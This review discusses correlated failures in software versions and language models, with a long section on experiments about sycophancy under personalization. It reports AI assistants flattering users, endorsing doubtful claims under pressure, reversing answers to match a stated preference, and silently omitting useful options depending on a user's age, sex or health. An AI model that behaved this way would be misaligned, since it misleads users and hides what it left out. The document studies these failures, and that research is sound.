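Cai and colleagues got better results from 34 student teams in Hong Kong, who each wrote a program to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from partly faulty sensors. In 100,000 tests, they found only 57 joint failures of two versions and none of three. All 57 involved the same badly written version. They estimated that a three-version system would be 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single version, compared with 80 to 330 times in an earlier NASA project with the same application. They credit the improvement to a clearer specification,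 better training and a more disciplined process, although the two projects differed in other ways, such as the programming language.

Programs can fail together because of different faults. In their reply, Knight and Leveson say that many of the faults in their programs seemed unrelated and sometimes occurred in quite different parts of the code. The programs failed together because certain inputs exposed a fault in each.

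### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software with little supervision, have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the missile experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had 23 models, each running in one of five agent systems, write the program in three languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

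The programs were again reliable and again tended to fail on the same inputs. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more failed on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio is lower than the roughly tenfold excess among the students' programs, but it depends heavily on how often individual versions fail. Among the Pascal programs alone, it was 155.

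Using different agents and languages did not prevent shared failures. The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the versions came from different agent systems. Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to one geometric mistake. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

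Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. A group could outvote one of the rare, very unreliable programs, but voting could not correct a mistake that two members shared. The programs that OpenAI's Codex wrote had no failures, so choosing Codex would have worked better than voting, though nobody could have known that in advance.

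Like Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues counted joint failures and did not check whether the wrong outputs matched. They counted a group of three as failed whenever at least two of its members failed. The wrong outputs probably did match for the geometric mistake, because each condition is either true or false, so two programs that get the same condition wrong must give the same wrong value.

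### Agreement between language models

Agreement given joint failure is easy to measure on multiple-choice tests, because two wrong answers match if they are the same option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the answers of more than 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards, and compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong.

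| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others on both leaderboards. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. The oddest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection. They were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 99.87 percent of the time.

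Identical mistakes can become less common as models improve, despite the finding about accurate models. Accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the joint failure rate can fall while agreement given joint failure rises. For example, two weak models that are both wrong on 30 percent of questions and agree on half of those make the same mistake on 15 percent of all questions. Two better models that are both wrong on 10 percent and agree on 80 percent of those make the same mistake on only 8 percent.

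Kim and colleagues also show that when one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, so identical mistakes go undetected, as they do in a majority vote. On Helm, each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20 percent is not a count of errors.

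A single model can be consistent in its mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions without the passages they referred to, repeating each question 1,200 times with the options shuffled. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99 percent of the time.

Bradley also compared 37 models on a harder test and found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. However, agreement on "wrong" answers can reflect flawed questions. Bradley examined the seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and found that in six of them the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

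### How much information ten copies provide

The error correlation between copies of one model determines how much a user gains by asking several of them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured it for four small models, using questions with one true answer and one common misconception or other falsehood. The correlation between copies of the same model averaged 0.679 and ranged from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. The average between different models was 0.396.

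They convert a correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If *N* forecasters have independent errors of equal variance, averaging their forecasts divides the variance by *N*. If each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging divides it only by *N*<sub>eff</sub>. With ρ = 0.679, averaging ten copies reduces the variance as much as averaging about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents with the cross-model correlation of 0.396 would be equivalent to about 2.2.

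Adding more copies barely helps, because *N*<sub>eff</sub> cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 for copies of one model. In the uncertain-flaw example, a million deployments are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues tested this in a simulated prediction market, where agents bet on the answers and the price reflects their combined opinion. A market of ten copies of Llama was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, but the ten copies clearly did not improve accuracy as ten independent forecasters would have. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

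Preference training, in which a model learns from people's or models' preferences between answers, seems to be part of the cause. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after this stage. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Using system prompts to give ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, reduced their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

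Each question had only one wrong option, so any two copies that got a question wrong had to give the same answer. McAllister and colleagues made the same point about yes-or-no outputs. The study therefore can't show whether the copies would have made the same mistake if they had more wrong options to choose from. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of questions may inflate the correlation, since the test is built around common misconceptions. The models were also small by the standards of 2026.

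### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

Models can fail together on hard questions without sharing a flaw. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each fail on 10 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones. On any given question, the models fail independently. Each model fails on 30 percent of the test, so a researcher who ignored difficulty would expect both to fail on 9 percent. They both fail on 13 percent, because the joint failures are concentrated on the hard questions. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the uncertain flaw, with "the question is hard" in place of "the flaw is present."

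*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises an objection based on this point. It shows that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement the researcher decides to expect. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, whose paper Nikhil Garg also co-wrote. Kim and colleagues had compared the models' agreement with the agreement expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Jo and colleagues instead used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

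Jo and colleagues then showed that the result also depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when analyzed alone, but the correlation among them reappeared as models from other companies were added. A question that every model in the sample gets wrong looks hard, and there is no sign that the models may share a weakness unless another model gets it right. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the models on Helm are independent or so similar that the method fails to detect the similarity. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look independent.

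Begin and colleagues compared copies of a single model outside the market. Each copy answered alone, so the only source of difference was the randomness with which the model picks its words, and the copies' failures on any given question were independent. A baseline that allowed for how hard each question was for that model would therefore explain away the whole correlation of 0.679, even though the copies had identical weights.

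"Difficulty" can also include a shared misconception. Jo and colleagues estimated it for each answer option, not just for each question. If every model tends to choose the same wrong option, the baseline counts this as a property of the option. This is reasonable if the option would mislead any competent reader, but not if the models all learned the same falsehood from the same websites.

The raw counts are still useful despite this objection. If two medical assistants recommend the same wrong drug in 5 percent of cases, patients receive that drug whether the cases were hard or the assistants learned from the same faulty source. The baseline matters for explaining the shared errors and choosing a remedy. If the fault came from one developer's training, a hospital could switch one assistant to a different model. If the cases were hard for every available model, switching would do little, and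 the hospital would need better information or a human doctor.

Comparing two correlations on the same questions is also more robust than comparing one correlation with chance. Questions that are hard for all models should raise the correlation between different models as well as between copies of one model, so they cannot easily explain why Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.396 for different models and 0.679 for copies. Their comparisons of models before and after preference training have the same advantage, though the training also changed the models' accuracy.

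All of these experiments gave every program or model the same question, but personalized assistants rarely get the same input. If an assistant always agrees with its user on yes-or-no questions, and users are each wrong half the time, independently of one another, then each deployment fails half the time and two fail together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. The error correlation is zero, so *N*<sub>eff</sub> for a million deployments would be a million, even though every failure came from the same mechanism. The correlation would be positive if the users shared a misconception, or if the researcher did not know in advance whether the model was sycophantic. The swap test, which experiments on sycophancy across personas rely on, would detect the deference even when the error correlation is zero.

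## Sycophancy across different users: what the experiments show

Several experiments have kept the question fixed and changed the user, as in the swap test. If sycophancy is one mechanism with many outputs, a model should fail for most users, and its wrong answer should change with the user's view.

### A neutral question from a user with an opinion

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct of these experiments as part of PRISK, their set of tests for the side effects of personalization. In many of the tests, the question was neutral and only the personal context contained an opinion. In one of these, the profile described a 20-year-old man who moved and photographed cars for a dealer and thought German Idealism was deliberately obscure. He asked for an evaluation of Hegel, a leading German Idealist. GPT-5.4 answered, "From your stated preference, this is probably the main point," and then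 criticized Hegel's writing as foggy.

Thirteen models answered under four conditions: with no personal context, with a profile, with passages retrieved from memory, and with both. A judge model, GPT-5.1, compared each answer with a general one and rated how far it shifted towards the user's preference. On a scale where 100 means no sycophancy, the average score was 86.9 without personal context, 67.3 with memory, 30.9 with a profile and 25.3 with both. Adding a profile lowered every model's score, by more than half for 11 of the 13. Memory had a less consistent effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with it (52.1) than without it (49.0).

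These levels are harder to interpret than the changes, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49 when it had no profile or memory to defer to. In the paper's text, Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from 55.1 to 0.9 when it receives a profile, but in its results table those scores belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Flash falls from 99.8 to 59.5. Both models became more sycophantic, so the mistake affects the size of Flash's drop but not its direction.

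Profile and memory together lowered the judge's rating by less than the sum of their separate effects. On the five-point scale, a profile alone lowered the rating by 2.08 points, memory alone by 0.56, and the two together by about 2.31. This may be because both supply the user's view, so having the second adds little. But the same pattern would appear if the rating was already near the bottom of the scale and couldn't fall much further.

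### The failure recurs, and its content reverses

Wang and colleagues then took 1,000 queries that had already elicited a sycophantic answer and tried each one under 20 different personalization conditions. They sorted the queries by how many of the personas triggered the failure again:

- For 57.8 percent of the queries, at least three quarters of the personas did.
- For 36.7 percent, between 25 and 70 percent did.
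- For 5.5 percent, a quarter or fewer did. Wang and colleagues call these queries profile-specific.

These figures put rough limits on the joint failure rate, the chance that two personas drawn at random both trigger sycophancy on the same query. If a query triggers it for at least 15 of 20 personas, that rate is at least 55 percent. The same arithmetic across all three groups gives a rate between about 34 and 76 percent on these queries. Failure therefore extends well beyond a few users, at least on questions that have already caused it once.

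The recurrence does not show whether users got the same answer, because Wang and colleagues do not say whether the 20 personas held different preferences. If nearly all of them disliked Hegel, nearly all would have received the same unflattering account of him, and a sycophantic assistant would have been hard to distinguish from one that was biased against Hegel regardless of the user.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favored A over B now favored B over A, and left the query unchanged. The response flipped in 94.8 percent of cases. This is an almost pure swap test, and the answers clearly depended mainly on the stated preference.

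The recurrence alone could come from a fixed bias that gives everyone the same answer, and the reversals alone could come from a few unusually influential profiles. Together they suggest a rule that applies to most users, with the direction of the slant depending on each user's preference. If two users with opposite preferences both get a sycophantic answer, the chance that both answers have the same slant would be about 5 percent at most. Multiplying this by the upper limit on the joint failure rate gives the same slanted answer on no more than about 4 percent of these queries. This calculation assumes that the reversal rate is the same for the 1,000 queries, which may not be exactly true. Two users with the same preference would usually get the same slant.

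Several features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. The 57.8 percent figure is the share of queries that failed for most personas, out of 1,000 that had already elicited sycophancy. If only one query in ten elicits sycophancy, those that fail for most personas would make up less than 6 percent of all queries. The memories were also synthetic, and every profile contained all ten attributes, which is more information than an assistant has about many users.

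GPT-5.1, which generated the queries and judged the answers, may also have rated some answers wrongly. Six people checked 34 of its sycophancy ratings and, on average, found the score and reasoning sound 84.8 percent of the time. But they were reviewing GPT-5.1's scores and explanations, and might have agreed less often if they had rated the answers themselves.

As with any swap test, the results also don't show what happens inside the models. Wang and colleagues did try one intervention, a prompt that made the model consider, before answering, whether it needed the personal information. Sycophancy scores improved in all five models, rising from almost zero to 42.5 in Claude Haiku 4.5, but every model still scored lower than it did without personal context. As with other broad fixes, the improvement is poor evidence that the models share a mechanism.

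A user may not notice the failure. In some answers, including the one about Hegel, the model said it was taking the user's preference into account. In others, it adopted the user's tone without mentioning it. For GPT-5.4-mini, the profile was judged separately to have shaped only 2 percent of responses, although the model's score had dropped from 99.5 to 64.6. Wang and colleagues infer that the profile worked implicitly, but the two judgments may be inconsistent.

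### Different users, different options

PRISK also tested whether personal context makes assistants leave out useful options, a failure that doesn't involve the user's opinions. Wang and colleagues combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice, such as how to earn extra money. For each request, they pooled the options that the assistant offered to any persona, about 20 in total, and had a model mark which would be useful to each persona. Without personal context, the 13 models offered 81.3 percent of the useful options on average. With a profile they offered 43.5 percent, and with a profile and memory 39.6 percent.

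The omissions varied with users' attributes. In a case study of the question about extra income, people aged 22 or younger tended to hear about online surveys and small digital tasks, and women about selling crafts and freelance photography. People in poor physical health heard less about better-paid work such as consulting. That last omission is hard to defend as good tailoring, because the instructions for marking useful options gave consulting as an example of work that is still reasonable for someone with a physical illness. The case study covered a single question and compared many pairs of options and attributes, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

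The mechanism is again shared and the content varies, but here the content depends on the kind of person the user seems to be rather than on what the user believes. The man who dislikes Hegel can at least recognize his own opinion when an assistant repeats it, but a woman who asks about extra income can't tell that the assistant left out consulting, or that it would have suggested consulting to a man.

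### A profile that fits its user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues put the user's opinion in the message itself. Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages written to suit 953 synthetic personas. Each message makes a claim that an assistant should not simply endorse, and adds some pressure to endorse it. In one, a high-school student has built a college essay around the claim that schools with gender-inclusive housing have fewer mental health crises. The student thinks the figure came from a reputable site, says the application is due in three days, and asks whether the essay is on the right track.

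Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent the same messages to 14 models, varied the accompanying context, and counted how often the models agreed inappropriately. The conversations ran to about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Material added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 (not statistically significant) |
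| A long series of math, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| A long record of the user's own conversations | +1.70 |
| A long record of a different person's conversations | +2.2 |

Adding the user's own profile increased sycophancy in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Rates without any added material also varied widely, from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent. Although the profile changed every model in the same direction, how often people would encounter sycophancy therefore depends heavily on which model they use.

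The profile also had a weaker effect when other text separated it from the message. It added 3.87 points instead of 6.97 when that text was a long series of technical questions, and only 1.82 when it was the user's own conversations. The conversations may already have supplied much of what was in the profile, or the models may have given less weight to text further away.

SycoDrift didn't reverse the users' claims, so it cannot show directly that the models would have endorsed the opposite claim. Still, a false belief in the model is a poor explanation for the increase. Each comparison used the same message with and without the profile, so only the information about the user changed. A model that already believed the student's claim about housing would have endorsed it either way.

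The tone of a message seems to have mattered much more than the user's personality. Two judge models rated how strongly each persona's description signaled a wish for agreement. With the matched profile, this rating had essentially no association with inappropriate agreement after Bhattacharjee and colleagues adjusted for other features of the messages and personas. Without personal context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages that signaled little openness to criticism and 14.0 percent of those that invited it.

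Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses and was also one of the 14 models tested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no clear sign that it favored its own answers. In their validation test of 299 responses, it flagged every response that most human annotators considered inappropriate, but also 24 that most considered acceptable, so the absolute rates may be somewhat high. Comparisons between conditions should be less affected, unless the grader's errors depend on the added material. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

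### Why another person's profile had so little effect

The two experiments seem to disagree. In PRISK, most personas triggered sycophancy on most of the retested queries, so it seemed to matter little whose profile the model received. In SycoDrift, a profile made a clear difference only if it belonged to the right person.

Part of the answer is that PRISK counted how often the failure happened again, whereas the main SycoDrift figures are changes from a starting level. Across PRISK's 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged about 22 percent with no profile, 22 percent with a different person's profile and 29 percent with the user's own. The models were therefore still sycophantic with a mismatched profile, at about the same rate as with no profile.

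The two experiments also differ in where the model gets the user's view. In the question about Hegel, the model could learn what the user thought only from the personal context, so any profile with an opinion on the subject gave it something to agree with. In SycoDrift, the model had access to the user's claim in every condition. The user's own profile added relevant information that another person's did not, because the messages exploited particular features of the persona, for example by stretching expertise in one field to cover another. A model with information about that expertise may be more likely to accept the claim or to avoid contradicting it.

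On this reading, the models in both experiments deferred to the user's view, and a profile matters when it reveals that view or gives it more weight. Part of the contrast also comes from PRISK retesting only queries that had already produced a sycophantic answer.

This explanation doesn't account for the results with conversations. A different person's profile had almost no effect on inappropriate agreement, but a different person's conversations raised it slightly more than the user's own conversations did. A mix of about 10 percent personal conversation and 90 percent technical questions had roughly the same effect as a mix with 50 percent personal conversation. The models may respond to a conversation being personal as well as to what the user believes. If so, the deployments share at least two mechanisms that lead to agreement, and only one depends on information about the user.

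Researchers could separate the two by repeating the SycoDrift test with each claim reversed, or by giving the PRISK models profiles that contain no opinion on the subject. If deference to a user's known view explains the slanted answers about Hegel, a user who has never expressed an opinion on philosophy should get a balanced answer.

### Two weeks of real conversations

The profiles in both experiments stated the user's characteristics outright. Real users reveal theirs more slowly and often never mention the subject at issue. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between GPT 4.1 Mini and 38 students at American colleges. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on topics including budgeting, car repairs and anime.

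In the first test, each model received either a student's conversations or a memory profile that a model had distilled from them, followed by one of ten accounts of a personal conflict. The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
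|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Sycophancy was common across students even without context. Adding context increased it in four of the five models, though in different ways, and in this small sample the increase had no significant association with the students' gender or politics. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the memory profiles, may have had more influence than the information about the students. Unrelated synthetic conversations also made two models more sycophantic, Llama 4 Scout by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9. The Llama results need particular caution because the model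 produced gibberish with some contexts, and Jain and colleagues had to exclude more than a third of the students' conversations for that model.

This test gives little evidence about whether the content of an answer follows the user, because the models were given the same ten conflicts for every student, always told from the side of the person at fault. To test whether answers followed a user's views, Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics, without knowing which explanations drew on their conversations.

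The match increased only when the model could infer the student's politics, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Conversations alone did not significantly increase it. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71 percent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 percent. A student who had used the assistant only for statistics homework might have given it no clues to their political views.

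This supports the explanation for the difference between PRISK and SycoDrift, since an assistant can't defer to a view it doesn't know. It also limits what the reversal experiment shows, because the 94.8 percent figure describes models that were given the user's preference. Answers probably follow users less closely when an assistant has to infer their views from ordinary conversations. Models may still become more agreeable in such cases, as two did after the synthetic conversations, but they would have less information for tailoring their answers to the user.

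### Questions of fact

Personalization increases sycophancy more on some topics than on others. Kelley and Riedl tested nine models and found no systematic increase on factual questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did find an increase on factual claims, but it was among the smaller effects. A matched profile raised inappropriate agreement with factual claims by 5.15 percentage points, from 16.57 percent, compared with 11.61 points for claims about the nature of AI, such as whether the assistant has feelings.

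The SycoDrift messages may explain why factual answers were affected at all. Each message combined a doubtful claim with pressure to accept it, so accepting the claim meant both agreeing with the user and avoiding an argument. Many factual questions contain neither a claim nor pressure; a user who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, for example, usually hasn't taken a position on the answer.

Personal context can cause factual errors even when a model is not deferring to the user. When Wang and colleagues added user profiles to questions from standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, accuracy fell by up to 4.3 percent. The correct answers did not depend on the user, and the users had expressed no opinion about them. The profiles seem to have been a distraction, so counting every error that appeared with a profile as sycophancy would mix up two different failures.

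### What training contributes

In SycoDrift, models agreed inappropriately in about 22 percent of cases before they received any personal context, so the profiles must have strengthened an existing tendency. Training is the obvious place to look for its source.

Much of the preference for agreement in the three datasets of people's choices is harmless, because people often chose the more agreeable answer when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the inappropriate answer in 10.9 percent of pairs and rejected it in 8.8 percent. The figures were 8.8 and 6.4 percent in HH-RLHF, and 6.6 and 6.5 percent in Community Alignment. The direct reward for telling people they are right when they are wrong is therefore small.

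A model might still learn sycophancy from the harmless cases. If users are usually right and people prefer answers that confirm it, a model could learn that agreement is rewarded whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the three datasets.

The preferences also depended on how the user had asked. In Chatbot Arena, voters favored the more agreeable answer by 21.8 points when the user was right and not open to criticism. When the user was wrong but had invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Similarly, the finished models agreed inappropriately most often with users who signaled that they did not want to hear objections. Models could easily learn this pattern from such votes, though the resemblance doesn't prove that these models did.

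In the experiment with automated judges, the small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 37.9 percent of cases after training with a neutral rubric. Rubrics for values such as supportiveness raised this already high rate by only about two points.

The effect grew with training, however. The gap between these rubrics and those that favored the opposite values grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, with no sign of leveling off. It was widest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. Training runs at large companies can last much longer, but they also use larger models and other safeguards, so the trend is weak evidence of what happens there.

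User ratings are unlikely to correct the problem. Annotators in PRISK rated the usefulness of answers at 4.1 out of 5 on average when the model had a profile and 3.9 when it had no personal context, even though the answers with a profile were far more sycophantic. A developer who trained on those ratings would have no reason to remove the sycophancy and perhaps a slight reason to keep it.

### Comparing the four studies

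None of the four studies estimates how often sycophancy occurs in real use. Wang and colleagues retested queries that had already failed, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages to provoke agreement, and Jain and colleagues combined real conversations with questions the students had not asked. The studies are better evidence about how widely the failure is shared and whether its content varies.

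| Study | Does the failure occur across users? | Does its content follow the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes. On 57.8% of queries that had already failed, at least 75% of personas triggered it again. | Yes, when the profile states a preference. Reversing it reversed 94.8% of responses. |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Yes. Models agreed inappropriately even without a profile, and a matched profile increased this in all 14. | Probably. Models endorsed the claims that users made, but the experiment did not reverse those claims. |
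| Jain and colleagues | Yes, though the effect of context depended on the model and the type of context. | Only when the model could infer the user's views. |
| Kelley and Riedl | Personalization caused no systematic rise on factual questions. | The result on factual questions does not settle this. |

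## How personalization changes the correlation between outputs

If profiles or memory reveal what each user thinks, a deferential model's outputs should differ more across deployments, even though the mechanism stays the same. The outputs should become roughly as correlated as the users' own views, so they will still be nearly uniform when most users believe the same thing.

### A simple model of deference

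This example uses invented numbers. Many deployments of one model each answer the same yes-or-no question. Each deployment repeats its user's view with probability *s* and otherwise gives the model's default answer. The default is the same in every deployment, equally likely to be yes or no, and independent of users' views. Each user is also equally likely to favor yes or no, and any two users' views have correlation *r*.

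For any two deployments, there are three possibilities:

- Both repeat their users' views, with probability *s*². Their outputs then have the same correlation as the users, *r*.
- Both give the default, with probability (1 − *s*)². Their outputs are then identical, so the correlation is 1.
- One repeats its user's view and the other gives the default. Their outputs are then unrelated, so the correlation is 0.

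Weighting each correlation by its probability gives

output correlation = *s*²*r* + (1 − *s*)²

| Chance of repeating the user's view (*s*) | Output correlation when *r* = 0.1 | Output correlation when *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose *r* is 0.1, so two random users agree 55 percent of the time. If *s* is 0.5, both deployments repeat their users a quarter of the time, which adds 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025, to the correlation between their outputs. Both also give the default a quarter of the time, which adds 0.25. If *s* is 0.9, the users contribute 0.081 and the default only 0.01, so most of the remaining correlation comes from the users.

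Now suppose that a rumor about a bank convinces most people that their deposits are unsafe, and *r* rises to 0.8, so two random users agree 90 percent of the time. At *s* = 0.9, the output correlation rises from 0.091 to about 0.66. The model has not changed, and someone who tested the assistants a week earlier would have found their outputs nearly independent.

The assistants' outputs are still less alike than their users' views, so the assistants did not create this correlation, though they did little to correct it. When users mostly disagree, the outputs can be more alike than the users' views. With *r* at 0.1, this happens whenever *s* is below about 0.82.

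Personalization can make outputs less correlated and still increase failures. Suppose the default answer is right 95 percent of the time and users are right half the time. If the assistants always give the default, two of them are both wrong on 5 percent of questions. If they repeat their users' views 90 percent of the time and *r* is 0.1, their outputs are more varied, but they are both wrong on about 23 percent of questions, more than four times as many.

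The assumption that the default is unrelated to users' views is probably wrong, because models learn from what people write. If the default had a correlation of 0.2 with each user's view, the third possibility would add 0.1 to the output correlation at *s* = 0.5, raising it from 0.275 to 0.375.

### Do answers follow the people who ask?

A model's outputs clearly change when a profile states a relevant preference, as the reversal experiment by Wang and colleagues showed. A user can also reveal a view without a profile. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries. The models' stances shifted with the user's choice of terms, political premises in the question, and any ideology the user stated. People who approach an issue from opposite sides may therefore get systematically different information from the same system.

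A model's default answers may already defer to an assumed user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models three standard sets of political questions, and under the usual neutral prompt their answers leaned left, as in earlier audits. The experiment then changed only the identity of the person asking. The paper argues that audit scores partly reflect models adapting their answers to whoever they infer is asking. If so, deployments without user information may produce similar answers because their models all defer to the same assumed person. With real profiles, the models would defer to many different people, but the mechanism would be the same.

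Models may also treat similar people as if they held the same views. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared factual answers to users from different demographic groups. Qwen-3-Max began some of its answers about border security with facts about enforcement and the rest with geography. Users who received the first kind had an average age of 39, compared with 21 for the second. The paper suggests that the model associates age and sex with opinions about border control. If so, *r* should measure the correlation among the views that a model attributes to its users, which may be higher than the correlation among their actual views.

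Answers tailored to different users may still have similar effects. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT remarks from personas with different politics, through either memory or custom instructions. Some answers covered the same topics but used different reasoning and vocabulary. If such answers persuaded both a conservative and a liberal to support the same policy, they would count as the same output when assessing the risk to the vote on that policy.

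### Outputs that stay alike

A model's answers can be very similar when nothing in the context distinguishes its users. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the maximum similarity. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

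These figures need a better baseline. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the apparent similarity comes from answering the same request.

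Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2 percent of the metaphors for time from 43 of the original models and in 80.5 percent of those from 15 other models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human baseline to show whether people's answers would be less concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

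They also reworded the request, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of variety across all the answers more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The wording became much more varied, but the ideas may not have. Another paper, *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026), describes the personas of heavily trained models as "different masks on the same face".

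Detailed personas do not guarantee different judgments either. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play 1,144 personas, each with up to 26 attributes, including age, nationality and political ideology. The personas rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. Most models gave a range of ratings, but political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any of these models' ratings. Qwen3-4B gave every persona the same rating on 17 of the scenarios. On a separate personality questionnaire, increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to make the spread of answers resemble that of real people.

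This seems to conflict with *Framing the Narrative*, where a stated ideology did change the models' answers. One likely reason is that *Framing the Narrative* asked about political topics, to which ideology is directly relevant, while Xiao and colleagues used general ethical scenarios and included ideology as one attribute among many. They also had the models play a person rather than respond to one. Their models were mostly small and did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini. Still, the comparison suggests that *s* varies from question to question, and that a long profile has little effect if none of it is relevant to the answer.

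Personas make outputs more varied when they are chosen to differ from one another. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon (2026) used an evolutionary search to generate varied sets of personas. On a test of creative uses for objects, these personas made responses 78.8 percent more diverse than the task prompt alone did. On open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' dataset, they separated responses nearly twice as much as random personas did. An assistant's users are not selected for variety, so random personas probably represent real deployments better.

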